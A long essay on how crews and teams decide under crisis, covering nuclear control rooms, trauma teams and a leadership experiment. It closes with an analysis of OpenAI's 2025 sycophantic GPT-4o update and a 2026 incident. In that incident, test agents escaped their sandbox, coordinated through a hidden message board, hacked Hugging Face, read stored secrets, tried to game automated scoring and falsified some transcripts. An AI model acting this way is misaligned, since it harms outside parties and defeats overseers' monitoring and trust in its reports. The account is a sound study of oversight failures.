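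When a crew splits up, one group's actions can interfere with the other's. In one crew, the group tracing the leak shut off equipment that the other group's next steps assumed was running. The groups noticed the conflict because they were telling each other what they did, and they resolved it. Crews that split up divided the diagnosis and the routine work between people, but they usually told the supervising operator about every major action before anyone took it, so that decisions still passed through one person.

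Roth and colleagues also scored each crew's teamwork on scales from 1 to 7. They compared 33 cases of good technical performance with four in which the crew never reached a correct diagnosis. (These add up to 37, not 38.) The better crews scored higher on communication (4.9 against 3.5), coordination (5.0 against 3.5) and adaptability (5.2 against 3.0). They also scored higher on openness, which covers asking for and offering suggestions (5.4 against 4.5), but that difference was not statistically significant.

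This is weak evidence that teamwork caused the better results. Roth alone gave the scores, and she had also prepared the transcripts, so she knew which crews had found the leaks. Crews tended to score high for adaptability if they detected and pursued the main symptoms, which is almost the same as performing well. With only four failures, one unusual crew could change the comparison considerably. Openness, the quality closest to pooled judgement, had the least support.

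The procedures were the other safeguard. In each scenario about one crew in ten failed to diagnose the problem, but Roth and colleagues note that following the procedures would eventually have led even these crews to protect the core. A crew can therefore protect the core despite a wrong diagnosis if the written steps don't depend on that diagnosis. But the crews sometimes relied on the procedures too heavily. In one scenario, a written caution allowed them to start the emergency water supply if conditions got worse. Most didn't realise that the choice was theirs and let conditions deteriorate until they reached a more explicit instruction.

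### Fourteen crews and how they talked

A crew is easiest to observe during routine work, but this may reveal little about how it will handle a crisis. Waller, Gupta and Giambatista (2004), in *Effects of adaptive behaviors and shared mental models on control crew performance*, studied 14 nuclear control-room crews as they monitored a plant, carried out routine procedures and dealt with nonroutine situations. The better and worse crews behaved much alike during monitoring and routine work, but in nonroutine situations they differed significantly in how they collected information and what they did to build a shared mental model.

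This agrees with the simulated leaks, where crews had to construct an explanation because the procedure didn't provide one. It also suggests that a manager can't choose the best crew for an unfamiliar failure by watching how smoothly each crew works during normal operation. The study doesn't show that building a shared picture improves a crew's performance, since crews that understand the plant better may find it easier to agree on one. A nonroutine situation also isn't necessarily a novel failure, because operators may have practised it many times.

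Agreement alone is not enough, since everyone in the Three Mile Island crew would probably have told an observer that the reactor had too much water when it actually had too little. How the crew forms its view also matters, particularly whether anyone checks it against evidence that could contradict it.

In *The Benefits of Flexible Team Interaction During Crises*, Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009) looked more closely at how crews talk. They recorded 14 crews, with 61 licensed operators in total, during the first 15 minutes of a simulated crisis in a replica of their own control room. The researchers coded what each person said and did, then used software to search the records for recurring sequences. For example, an operator might report a pressure, the supervisor might repeat it and the operator might confirm it. Waller worked on both studies of 14 crews, and the studies may overlap,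 so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

Stachowski and colleagues found that higher-performing control-room crews had fewer communication patterns, and that these patterns were shorter and less complex, with fewer people taking part and less back-and-forth. This supported the view that habits which normally help will fail as a crisis changes. Earlier research by Barbara Kanki and colleagues gave reason to expect the opposite. They had found that better airline crews varied their communication less, which suggested that crews should learn standard patterns.

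The result is evidence against training crews to respond to every crisis with the same fixed sequence of exchanges. When the researchers reviewed the recordings again, they noticed that weaker crews received information passively and let the written protocol determine how they interpreted the event, while stronger crews used the protocol as a tool and also interacted in ways it didn't prescribe. The researchers formed this impression afterwards, so it needs a separate test. But it resembles what happened in the simulated leaks, where crews could be delayed for a very long time if they waited for a procedure step to mention the low-pressure system.

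The software counted repeated patterns of interaction, not the facts that people contributed, so its counts are not evidence that crews do better with less input. Crew J got the most valuable fact of the exercise from a single question and answer, when its supervising operator asked the technical adviser what had come on before the shutdown. A crew could have few, short patterns because its members ask precise questions or because they don't share information. Crews that split up would also tend to have fewer people in each conversation, even if they gathered more information overall.

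According to Stachowski and colleagues, the effective crews were less inclusive and more directive, which is harder for supporters of pooled judgement to explain away. They recommended training crews to be brief without losing shared knowledge, which is sensible, but their study didn't test whether such training works. In the opening minutes, a crew may benefit from a leader who gives orders to the few people who need them.

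Causation could also run the other way, with crews talking more, repeating themselves and drawing in more people because they don't understand what is happening. Long, elaborate exchanges would then be a symptom of trouble, and ordering crews to say less would only hide it. The researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning crews to different ways of communicating, but not by observing what crews choose to do. If the people scoring performance liked brisk, confident conversation, that could also explain some of the association.

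The study also covered only 14 crews, all from one plant and all made up of men. The main comparison, of how many patterns the crews had, gave a p-value of 0.08. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time, which is more than the 5% researchers usually accept. Because the study compared crises only with other crises, it can't show whether effective crews talk differently in an emergency than on an ordinary shift.

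The 15-minute limit may matter most for novel failures. Crew J held its conference 29 minutes after the shutdown, when the first actions were complete and there was time to spread out the drawings. The first 15 minutes at Three Mile Island included Frederick's decision to cut the emergency cooling, but ended half an hour before Kunder arrived and more than two hours before anyone closed the block valve.

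## Trauma teams: when directive leadership works better

In the reactor simulations, one crew waited half an hour to hold a conference. That would be too late for many trauma patients. A hospital trauma team assembles when an ambulance or helicopter brings in a seriously injured patient. It has to keep the patient alive, find out what is wrong and start treatment. *Dynamic Delegation* (Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, 2006) studied an American trauma centre where a team typically existed for 15 to 60 minutes.

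Three kinds of doctor may lead a trauma team. The *attending surgeon* is the most experienced and has final responsibility for the patient. The *fellow* has finished the usual surgical training and stays for an extra year to specialise. *Residents* are qualified doctors still in training, and some may have joined the unit only days ago. They work with an anaesthesiologist, a nurse and a technician.

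Research on trauma teams seems to contradict the case for pooling judgements in a crisis. For *Team leadership and coordination in trauma resuscitation*, Yun, Faraj and colleagues (2003) spent six months observing admissions, shadowing teams and interviewing specialists. They concluded that directive leadership worked better when the patient was severely injured or the team was inexperienced, and that empowering leadership worked better when the injury was less severe or the team had more experience. They presented these ideas as propositions developed from the fieldwork, which still needed testing. Yun, Faraj and Sims (2005) tested them in *Contingent Leadership and Effectiveness of Trauma Resuscitation Teams*, and the results agreed with the fieldwork on all four points.

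### What the 2005 study measured

Published descriptions of the 2005 study differ on its design. Sims, Faraj and Yun (2009), in *When should a leader be directive or empowering?*, call it "a quantitative experimental approach". Ford, Menchine and colleagues (2016), in *Leadership and Teamwork in Trauma and Resuscitation*, a review of 16 studies, list it as an observational study with an unknown sample size. They add that it measured leadership effectiveness with a scale adapted from earlier research by Craig Pearce and Henry Sims on teams managing organisational change.

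What the result means depends on the study's design. In an observational study, researchers would record how leaders behaved with real patients and how well their teams did. In an experiment, they would choose the leadership style themselves. A hospital could hardly assign styles at random when patients might be dying, so an experiment would more likely have asked staff to rate descriptions of cases. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the scores came from real resuscitations or imagined ones. Neither includes patient survival, and most of the studies in the review by Ford and colleagues measured how quickly and completely teams worked rather than patient outcomes. It is safest to treat the 2005 result as evidence about how well leadership scored on a scale.

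Such scores might partly reflect custom. Sims and colleagues observed that attending surgeons became more directive as a patient came closer to death. Staff who had always seen surgeons do this might rate it as effective because they expected it.

*A Contingency Model of Team Leadership for Emergency Medical Teams* (Kemp, 2014), a master's thesis, later tested the theory using observations of teams practising newborn resuscitation on a simulator. Kemp expected directive leadership to help in general, and most when the team was inexperienced and the situation complex. The observations supported neither prediction. One thesis can easily miss a real effect, but this result is a reason not to treat the 2005 finding as settled.

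### Handing over the lead is not pooling

At the trauma centre, "empowering" leadership mostly meant delegation rather than pooled judgement. The attending surgeon let a resident make the decisions and lead the team for that patient, so one person was still in charge, though a less experienced one.

Sims and colleagues describe how residents earned this responsibility. At first a resident only watched while the attending surgeon explained each decision aloud. Later the surgeon asked the resident for recommendations, then stood beside the resident, who carried out procedures. Eventually the surgeon watched from the edge of the treatment bay or worked elsewhere in the building. The surgeon asked for recommendations in order to teach, and told the resident whether each answer was correct. This differs from consultation during a novel failure, when the leader asks because she doesn't know the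 answer.

The 2005 study therefore compared an expert who decides with an expert who lets others decide. Unsurprisingly, the expert should decide when the patient is badly hurt. The comparison doesn't show whether the expert would do even better by first asking what the others had noticed.

The finding about experience fits how pooling judgements works, since an attending surgeon's advantage over new residents is large and shrinks as the residents improve. Yun and colleagues also found that empowering leaders provided more opportunities to learn, so a hospital may reasonably accept a slightly worse decision about a minor injury to train doctors for major ones.

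### Severe injuries can be familiar

The trauma centre studied in *Dynamic Delegation* admitted more than 7,000 patients a year. About a fifth of them, or roughly four a day, had been injured by violence such as shootings and stabbings. A gunshot wound may kill a patient within minutes but be familiar to the staff, who have treated many, while someone who walks in after a minor fall may have a symptom that none of the doctors can explain.

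Ford and colleagues describe the 2005 result in terms of the Injury Severity Score, which rates how badly injuries have damaged the body. A high score doesn't mean the injury is new to the team. The finding that directive leadership suits severe injuries is therefore compatible with the argument that rank becomes a weaker guide in novel failures.

Severe cases also differ from mild ones in how much time and help the team has. *The pace of a trauma resuscitation* reports that teams treated severely injured patients faster. It also cites an earlier study in which resuscitation took about 35 minutes for severely injured patients and 46 minutes for the others, but a larger and more experienced team treated the severely injured. If directive leadership works better in severe cases, the reason could be that the team has less time or that more people need coordinating.

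### An experiment that varied familiarity

Post, De Smet and colleagues (2022), in *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?*, came much closer to testing novelty itself. They put 216 students, two-thirds of them from a Belgian military academy, into teams of three to deal with simulated chemical fires. In each team, a fire commander led a police officer and a chemical specialist. Each member knew rules and facts that the others didn't. Together they had to decide which buildings to evacuate, which roads to close and where to send the fire crews.

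The researchers randomly assigned half of the 72 teams to directive leadership and half to participative leadership. In each team, they chose as leader the member who most preferred the assigned style, then coached that person with instructions, suggested phrases and a film clip. They asked directive leaders to take charge and give instructions, and participative leaders to encourage the others to offer ideas. The leader recorded the final decision in both conditions, so participative leadership here was close to consultative command.

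After two practice firefighting scenarios, every team faced two more of the same kind and two unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar scenarios, for example, a resource the team had relied on was missing, or the team could not put out every fire. Teams had up to ten minutes per scenario. An algorithm scored their accuracy from 0 to 100 by comparing the cost of their decisions with the lowest possible cost.

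The study's statistical model implies that directive leaders' teams scored about 14 points higher than participative leaders' teams in familiar emergencies, but about 10 points lower in unfamiliar ones. Directive leaders' teams did some 24 points worse in unfamiliar emergencies than in familiar ones, while participative leaders' teams did almost equally well in both. Directive leaders' teams were also about 80 seconds faster in familiar emergencies, but they weren't reliably faster in unfamiliar ones, so speed did little to make up for their less accurate decisions.

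This is the most direct evidence so far that novelty changes how a team should decide, but it needs replication. The two groups of leaders didn't behave very differently. On a five-point scale, independent observers rated the directive leaders 3.86 for directiveness and the participative leaders 3.59. Team members noticed no significant difference in how participative their leaders were. It is a little surprising that such a small difference in behaviour produced such large differences in accuracy.

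Some of the unfamiliar fires were also more severe, because they involved more chemicals or the team couldn't put them all out. But severity probably doesn't explain the result. If it favours directive leadership, it should have helped the directive leaders' teams in those fires, but they did worse.

A more important limitation is that the researchers gave all three members the same amount of expertise. An attending surgeon knows far more about injuries than a new resident, even when a case puzzles her. The experiment shows the value of asking when knowledge is evenly spread, which is more likely in a novel failure than in a routine one but far from certain.

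### Four kinds of case

None of these studies compared all four combinations of severity and familiarity. Taken together with the evidence from aviation, they suggest the following arrangements:

| | Familiar to the senior doctor | Unfamiliar to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | The senior doctor directs the team through a practised routine | One leader controls the immediate danger while asking short, specific questions about the cause |
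| **Mild** | A junior doctor leads while a senior one supervises | The team takes time to compare explanations before it commits itself |

The left-hand column is better supported because it matches what the trauma researchers saw and what staff thought effective. In a mild but unfamiliar case, the main risk is that nobody senior hears about it. An attending surgeon who steps back because the patient is in no danger may leave a resident alone with a problem that would puzzle the whole team.

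Cases that are both severe and unfamiliar are the hardest, and have the least direct evidence. Suppose a patient's blood pressure keeps falling although the team has stopped all the bleeding it can find. The attending surgeon can order a transfusion at once and, while someone fetches the blood, take a few seconds to ask the nurse which drugs the patient has had and the anaesthesiologist what has changed since the patient arrived. The team needs someone to issue the first orders, just as the pilots had to control their aircraft before they could discuss what was wrong with it, but it can keep looking for the cause while it carries out those orders.

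The leader also has to recognise whether the situation is familiar or novel. Post and colleagues warn that people tend to think a situation is more familiar than it is, so a team may follow its usual routine with a directive leader until it is too late to try anything else. A severe injury could make this mistake more likely, because it gives the team many familiar tasks.

### How senior doctors lend out the lead

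To find out who led trauma teams, Klein and colleagues interviewed 33 staff and spent about 250 hours watching the treatment of some 175 patients, usually from about ten feet away. The staff gave different answers, but most named three leaders: the attending surgeon, the fellow and the resident who had admitted the patient. One fellow said, "You don't take a vote on what to do with the patient", and staff expected only one of the three to direct the team at any moment.

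The active leader wasn't always the most senior doctor in the room. In one case, the lead passed from a fellow to the attending surgeon and back within minutes. The team was treating the victim of a car accident when the surgeon walked in, glanced at the patient and sat down about eight feet from the bed with a soft drink and some notes, leaving the fellow in charge. A few minutes later the patient moaned in pain. The surgeon went to the bedside, questioned the fellow, ordered specific tests and procedures, and returned to his chair.

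Klein and colleagues use the term *dynamic delegation* for repeatedly handing the lead to a junior doctor and taking it back. The surgeons resumed control whenever they thought the patient needed it, whereas managers usually leave a delegated task with the other person. The surgeons were more likely to take over when the patient's condition was urgent or unfamiliar, and they delegated more to juniors they trusted. Some surgeons also liked to be in control more than others.

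This is weaker support for following the senior person in a novel failure than it seems, because Klein and colleagues defined a novel condition as one unfamiliar to the staff, "especially residents". The attending surgeon may have treated it many times. If so, when she takes back the lead, she has relevant experience to draw on, which she would lack in a truly novel failure.

A surgeon who doesn't know what is wrong with the patient might still have good reason to take charge. Staff told the researchers that surgeons delegated only if they were confident they could correct a junior's mistakes, and she can't be sure of that. This justifies keeping control of the treatment, but doesn't make her first diagnosis any more likely to be right. She can lead as one resident recommended, by standing back to hear the others' assessments and then deciding what to do.

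Standing back may also help leaders oversee the team. Ford and colleagues report that teams performed worse when their leaders took part in the treatment, because those leaders were less able to oversee everything else. Captains who fly while making the main decisions have a similar problem. The teams may also have performed worse because leaders step in when a resuscitation is already going badly.

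The study describes how this unit used dynamic delegation, but doesn't show that it saved more patients than a simpler arrangement would have. The researchers asked the last 23 people they interviewed whether their tentative conclusions were right. About 40% called them entirely accurate and the others suggested changes, but people may be reluctant to reject a summary that researchers have spent months preparing. The centre may be the one that Yun and colleagues studied. Both studies took place in leading trauma centres in the same region, and Yan Xiao worked on both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were known to come from different hospitals.

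### When the senior person doesn't know most

Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents, have a different model of how authority should move, called deference to expertise. The crew of United 232 followed it when they gave Fitch back the throttles. Sims and colleagues similarly describe military Special Forces as known for using the most qualified person regardless of rank.

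Dynamic delegation often moves the lead for the opposite reason. A junior doctor gets it when the case is safe enough to learn from, and a senior doctor takes it back when the case becomes difficult. An attending surgeon can always overrule a fellow, and a fellow can overrule a resident, but not the other way round. This usually puts the best-informed doctor in charge of difficult cases, because rank in the unit largely follows years of training. But if a fellow has seen a rare condition that the attending surgeon hasn't, the fellow has no right to take the lead and must persuade her.

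The nurses provided a partial remedy. They ranked below the residents, but an attending surgeon said that they knew more than most of the residents they worked with. If a resident was making a mistake, a nurse would either tell him to stop or fetch the attending surgeon. Residents regularly complained that the nurses had too much power, and the senior doctors took the nurses' side. Nurses could therefore correct residents who outranked them, with the attending surgeon's support. Correcting the attending surgeon would be harder, since the team had no more senior doctor to fetch.

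Under pressure, a team can see who outranks whom but has to infer who knows most. Senior doctors judged what residents knew by watching them work and asking what they planned to do next. An anaesthesiologist quoted by Sims and colleagues warned residents that with a very sick patient he would take over if they didn't succeed quickly. In each of these checks, a senior doctor was assessing a junior one. In a novel case, the attending surgeon could test everyone's knowledge, including her own, by asking who has treated anything like it and what each theory predicts the next test will show.

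*Identifying and strengthening resident leadership skills* found that clinical experience alone did not determine how successful a team leader was. When there was a larger gap between the independence junior residents wanted and what their leaders gave them, the juniors felt less comfortable voicing their opinions, but the teams finished their tasks faster. A hospital that judged leaders by speed might therefore reward some whose juniors keep quiet. Succar, Hazime and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lead the room* that few studies have examined how different leadership styles affect trainees' behaviour in trauma teams.

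Sharing the lead between two senior specialists is closer to pooling than handing it to a resident is. Ford and colleagues describe a study by Aleksandra Sarcevic and others of 268 cases at two trauma centres. When emergency physicians and surgeons made decisions together, they agreed more and treated patients faster than when one decided alone or each decided separately. *Interprofessional teamwork in the trauma setting*, another review, reports from the same research that a single leader helped people exchange information because everyone knew who was in charge, but also made unnecessary procedures more likely. A second specialist may prevent some of these by asking what a procedure is for.

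The study was observational, so physicians who already got on well may have been more willing to share decisions. Ford and colleagues don't report whether sharing helped more in unusual cases than in routine ones. But the result counts against the assumption that a second decision-maker must slow a team down. Two specialists who decide separately can also lose time, for example by giving the nurses conflicting orders.

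### When the symptoms point the wrong way

A team's obvious diagnosis may be wrong. Tschan, Semmer and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory*, gave 20 groups of physicians a simulated emergency in which some symptoms suggested the wrong illness. Six groups made the correct diagnosis unaided, eight made it with help, and six missed it. Since some groups succeeded unaided, the illness was evidently within doctors' knowledge, so the case is better evidence about ambiguity than about novelty.

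The researchers expected groups to do better if they considered more information, reasoned more explicitly, and spoke to the whole room instead of to one colleague. Explicit reasoning and talking to the room were associated with correct diagnoses, but considering more information was not. This seems to conflict with the laboratory finding that groups decide better when members share more facts that only they know. One explanation is that a fact which could fit two illnesses doesn't help until someone says what it implies. A colleague can challenge "the pressure is low, so it must be the lung" much more easily than a bare pressure reading.

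With only 20 groups, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from extra information. We also can't be sure that reasoning aloud caused the better diagnoses, because physicians who are close to the right answer may find it easier to explain their thinking.

Some groups also failed to use a crucial fact that one member had just read. Physicians often looked at the patient's chart without reporting what mattered in it, and their silence suggested to the others that it contained nothing important. Teams usually benefit from *transactive memory*, a shared understanding of who knows what, because nobody then has to remember everything. Here the others relied on a colleague who didn't pass on what he had read, which Tschan and colleagues call "illusory transactive memory". A leader could guard against this by asking whoever has the chart to read out the main entries, even if they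 seem irrelevant.

The wrong diagnosis also changed what some physicians heard. It implied that the patient's lungs should sound different from each other, and some physicians reported a difference even though the simulator produced identical sounds on both sides. A leader who says "I think it's the left lung, have a listen" may therefore get a second opinion that only repeats her own. She would do better to ask a colleague to listen to both lungs and describe them before she tells him what she suspects.

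## Two failures at OpenAI: the GPT-4o update of 2025 and the Hugging Face attack of 2026

In April 2025, some testers at OpenAI felt that a new version of ChatGPT was slightly off, but the company had no test for what was wrong with it. OpenAI released the version and began withdrawing it four days later.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An *agent* is an AI model set up to carry out tasks by operating a computer.) As with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. In both cases we know much more about what people noticed than about how they discussed it.

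### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of the 2025 release. The update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. Besides flattering users, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

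Engineers train such a model by having it write answers, scoring them on several measures, and adjusting it to produce more high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, and each looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

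OpenAI checked the new version in four ways before releasing it. Automated tests measured its abilities and some of its behaviour, and safety tests mostly measured whether it would help malicious users. Experienced staff chatted with it, which the company called "vibe checks". A small number of users also tried it, and OpenAI compared their clicks and preferences with those of other users.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave no figures for either, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence was. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy during these checks, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Other OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their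 work was not yet part of the release process. Those researchers might have recognised what the testers were sensing, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone asked them.

### Who decided, and on what evidence

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

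OpenAI wrote that "we" made the decision, without naming a person or committee. It didn't say how many testers had doubts, whether they wanted a delay, or whether they took part in the final discussion. An executive may have overruled them, a committee may have voted, or a group that included the testers may have agreed to go ahead. The evidence fits all three, so it doesn't show whether pooled judgement would have done better.

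We know more about how OpenAI ranked its evidence. A failed safety test could block a release, but a tester's unease about the model's personality could not, and it counted for less than users' clicks. A junior employee who applied those priorities would probably have made the same decision as the most senior executive. The explanation that one kind of evidence outranked another is therefore better supported than the explanation that people in authority overruled a minority. But somebody had chosen those priorities, so authority may have mattered earlier, when the company decided what could block a release.

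In one sense OpenAI did follow a crowd, since the trial combined the reactions of many users, but users who enjoy flattery make correlated errors. The trial was also a poor check on the training because one of its measures of success was thumbs-up clicks, which the model had been trained to get. A model that had become better at winning approval would do well in the trial whether or not it was good for its users. The expert testers were fewer, but their judgement was more independent of the training, so each of them deserved more weight than a single user.

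Their doubts are easy to overrate in hindsight, though. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about nearly every update, their unease was weak evidence of a problem with this one. But as with the lone warning of a leak at the chemical plant, even a doubt that is probably wrong can justify waiting if the possible harm is large enough and the delay would reveal the problem. OpenAI mentions no deadline for this update, so a few days' delay would probably have done little harm.

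The company could have used those days to ask the testers for examples of answers that felt wrong, and then compared the old and new versions on similar questions. The testers' colleagues could then have checked these impressions.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and spent the next two days watching how people used the new version. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They didn't wait for a complete diagnosis, and the following Friday OpenAI still described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. It could act this fast because restoring the old version was safe whatever the cause.

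Afterwards OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes affect which evidence can stop a release, but they don't settle who decides when testers and measurements disagree or give the testers a veto.

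### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI explains in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. The test environment should have kept them off the internet, but they could download approved software from a store inside OpenAI's network, and they used this store to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

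People at OpenAI saw parts of this on three occasions before the attack:

| Date | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
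| 5 July | After the store failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the gaps they knew about |

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised the alarm and the responders worked out much of what was happening. Their mistake was to advise that the run could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps the staff expected agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers, so they took the alarming activity as a sign that the test was working. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly explained away a hot drain pipe. OpenAI doesn't say whom the on-call staff advised or whether anyone senior knew about it. As far as the record shows, the on-call staff themselves thought the run could continue, rather than being overruled by a more confident boss.

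The responders reacted much more strongly on 5 July, when they had evidence of a serious break-in. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board and didn't see the significance of the agents' communication. Other staff had found a message board eight days earlier, so this looks like a hidden profile. We can't be sure, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the same responders worked on both incidents, what they wrote down, or what the leaders asked them. So we can't conclude that a fuller discussion would have brought the facts together.

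The repairs on 5 and 6 July dealt with flaws in the store but not with what the agents had learned to do. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out came from later runs. Delaying the restart until somebody understood why the agents were communicating would probably have helped more.

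Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as showing that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Better monitoring can help a team that misses a sign, but the staff on 27 June had already seen it. They needed a reason to stop the run, and perhaps clearer authority to do so.

### From the attack to the training pause

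The next table follows the human response from the attack onwards.

| Step | Who had the information | Who was told | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security team; there is no sign that OpenAI knew | Unclear | Hugging Face, which cut off the intruders' access |
| Disclosure, 16 July | Hugging Face, which knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose | Law enforcement and the public | Hugging Face |
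| Finding the source, 19–20 July | OpenAI's responders and Hugging Face each had part of it | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | OpenAI's responders stopped the test runs |
| Containment and pauses, from 20 July | OpenAI's response teams | OpenAI's executives, through regular reports | OpenAI names nobody |

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". According to co-founder Thomas Wolf, whose account appears in ETN's Finnish article *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, the security team first noticed a large number of simultaneous attempts to break in. Some were clumsy, but there were so many that the team soon realised this was no ordinary human attack.

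The team then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked the work. The team succeeded with an open model that it could run on its own computers. This was the Chinese model GLM 5.2, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, and the team used it to go through a record of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's own dates on his website. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face still didn't know who was behind the attack three days later. The company could act without knowing, because shutting out an intruder is sensible whoever the intruder is. We have no record of who at Hugging Face proposed cutting off access or whether anyone objected.

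On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already said that an AI agent was responsible, and OpenAI's responders had dealt with agents that took over part of the company's own network. The connection seems obvious now, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the people who contacted Hugging Face knew about those incidents.

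The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, and took control of one of the machines running the software store. We can't tell how much of the delay went into noticing the alert, diagnosing the problem or deciding what to do, because OpenAI doesn't say when a person first looked at the alert.

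On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere on the internet. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation. Neither company's evidence was conclusive alone, but the two sets together left little doubt. This is the clearest example in either case of people combining facts they held separately, though it was an easy one because anyone can recognise a matching credential.

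OpenAI blocked ExploitGym the same day and cut most of the test environment's connections. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the model itself and others derived from it. On 29 July, however, it shut down another version from the same family that it had since identified. An order to stop everything can fail if the people carrying it out don't have a complete list of what to stop.

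OpenAI later went further and paused all training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, until it had stricter safeguards, as SMARTmania reported in October. Executives received regular reports during the July response, but we don't know who first proposed either pause, argued against it, or had the final say.

### Where the outside investigators agree and differ

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, also examined the attack. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators agreed with OpenAI that a research model drove much of the activity alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, that some of the tasks were impossible, and that the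 agents were trying to cheat.

According to OpenAI, the agents carried out the attack to find solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Which explanation is right affects what the people in charge should do next. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents wanted answers, but agents that want to fool the scoring might go after the scoring system and its records instead.

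Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Investigators and overseers rely on such transcripts, so a falsified one could lead to a common-cause error.

The agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence because they were not fully independent. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, suggested changes to the investigators' text and could remove any non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from exceptions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, but that report drew partly on their work. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the period of 7 to 13 July.

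Because of that choice, the outside investigators neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI on who knew what and who decided. The main investigation began after the on-call staff had advised against stopping the June run and after the leaders had overlooked the message board on 5 July, and it ended before the alert of 19 July. It also did not cover OpenAI's own investigation of the incident.

### Warnings from employees, and official inquiries

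Journalists and public officials have paid more attention to the people involved. Two employees raised concerns with top executives months before the attack, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. According to Business Standard's (2026) summary of the same article, the employees wrote in e-mails that they worried the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing.

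If this is accurate, it is a clearer case of authority overruling a minority than the GPT-4o release. But the employees were warning about weak monitoring in general, not diagnosing a failure in progress. We also don't know how many other warnings the executives received about problems that never occurred. The executives' reported reason was the schedule, so they could have agreed with the employees about the risk and still chosen speed. In that case, listening to more people might not have changed the decision.

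Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the attack, and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that he blamed decisions by OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI attributes the advice of 27 June to on-call staff. Both could be right, since leaders decide how much authority on-call staff have and when those staff must call someone more senior.

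On 16 November California sued OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of poor security and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. NPR adds that after the attack OpenAI had admitted to not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

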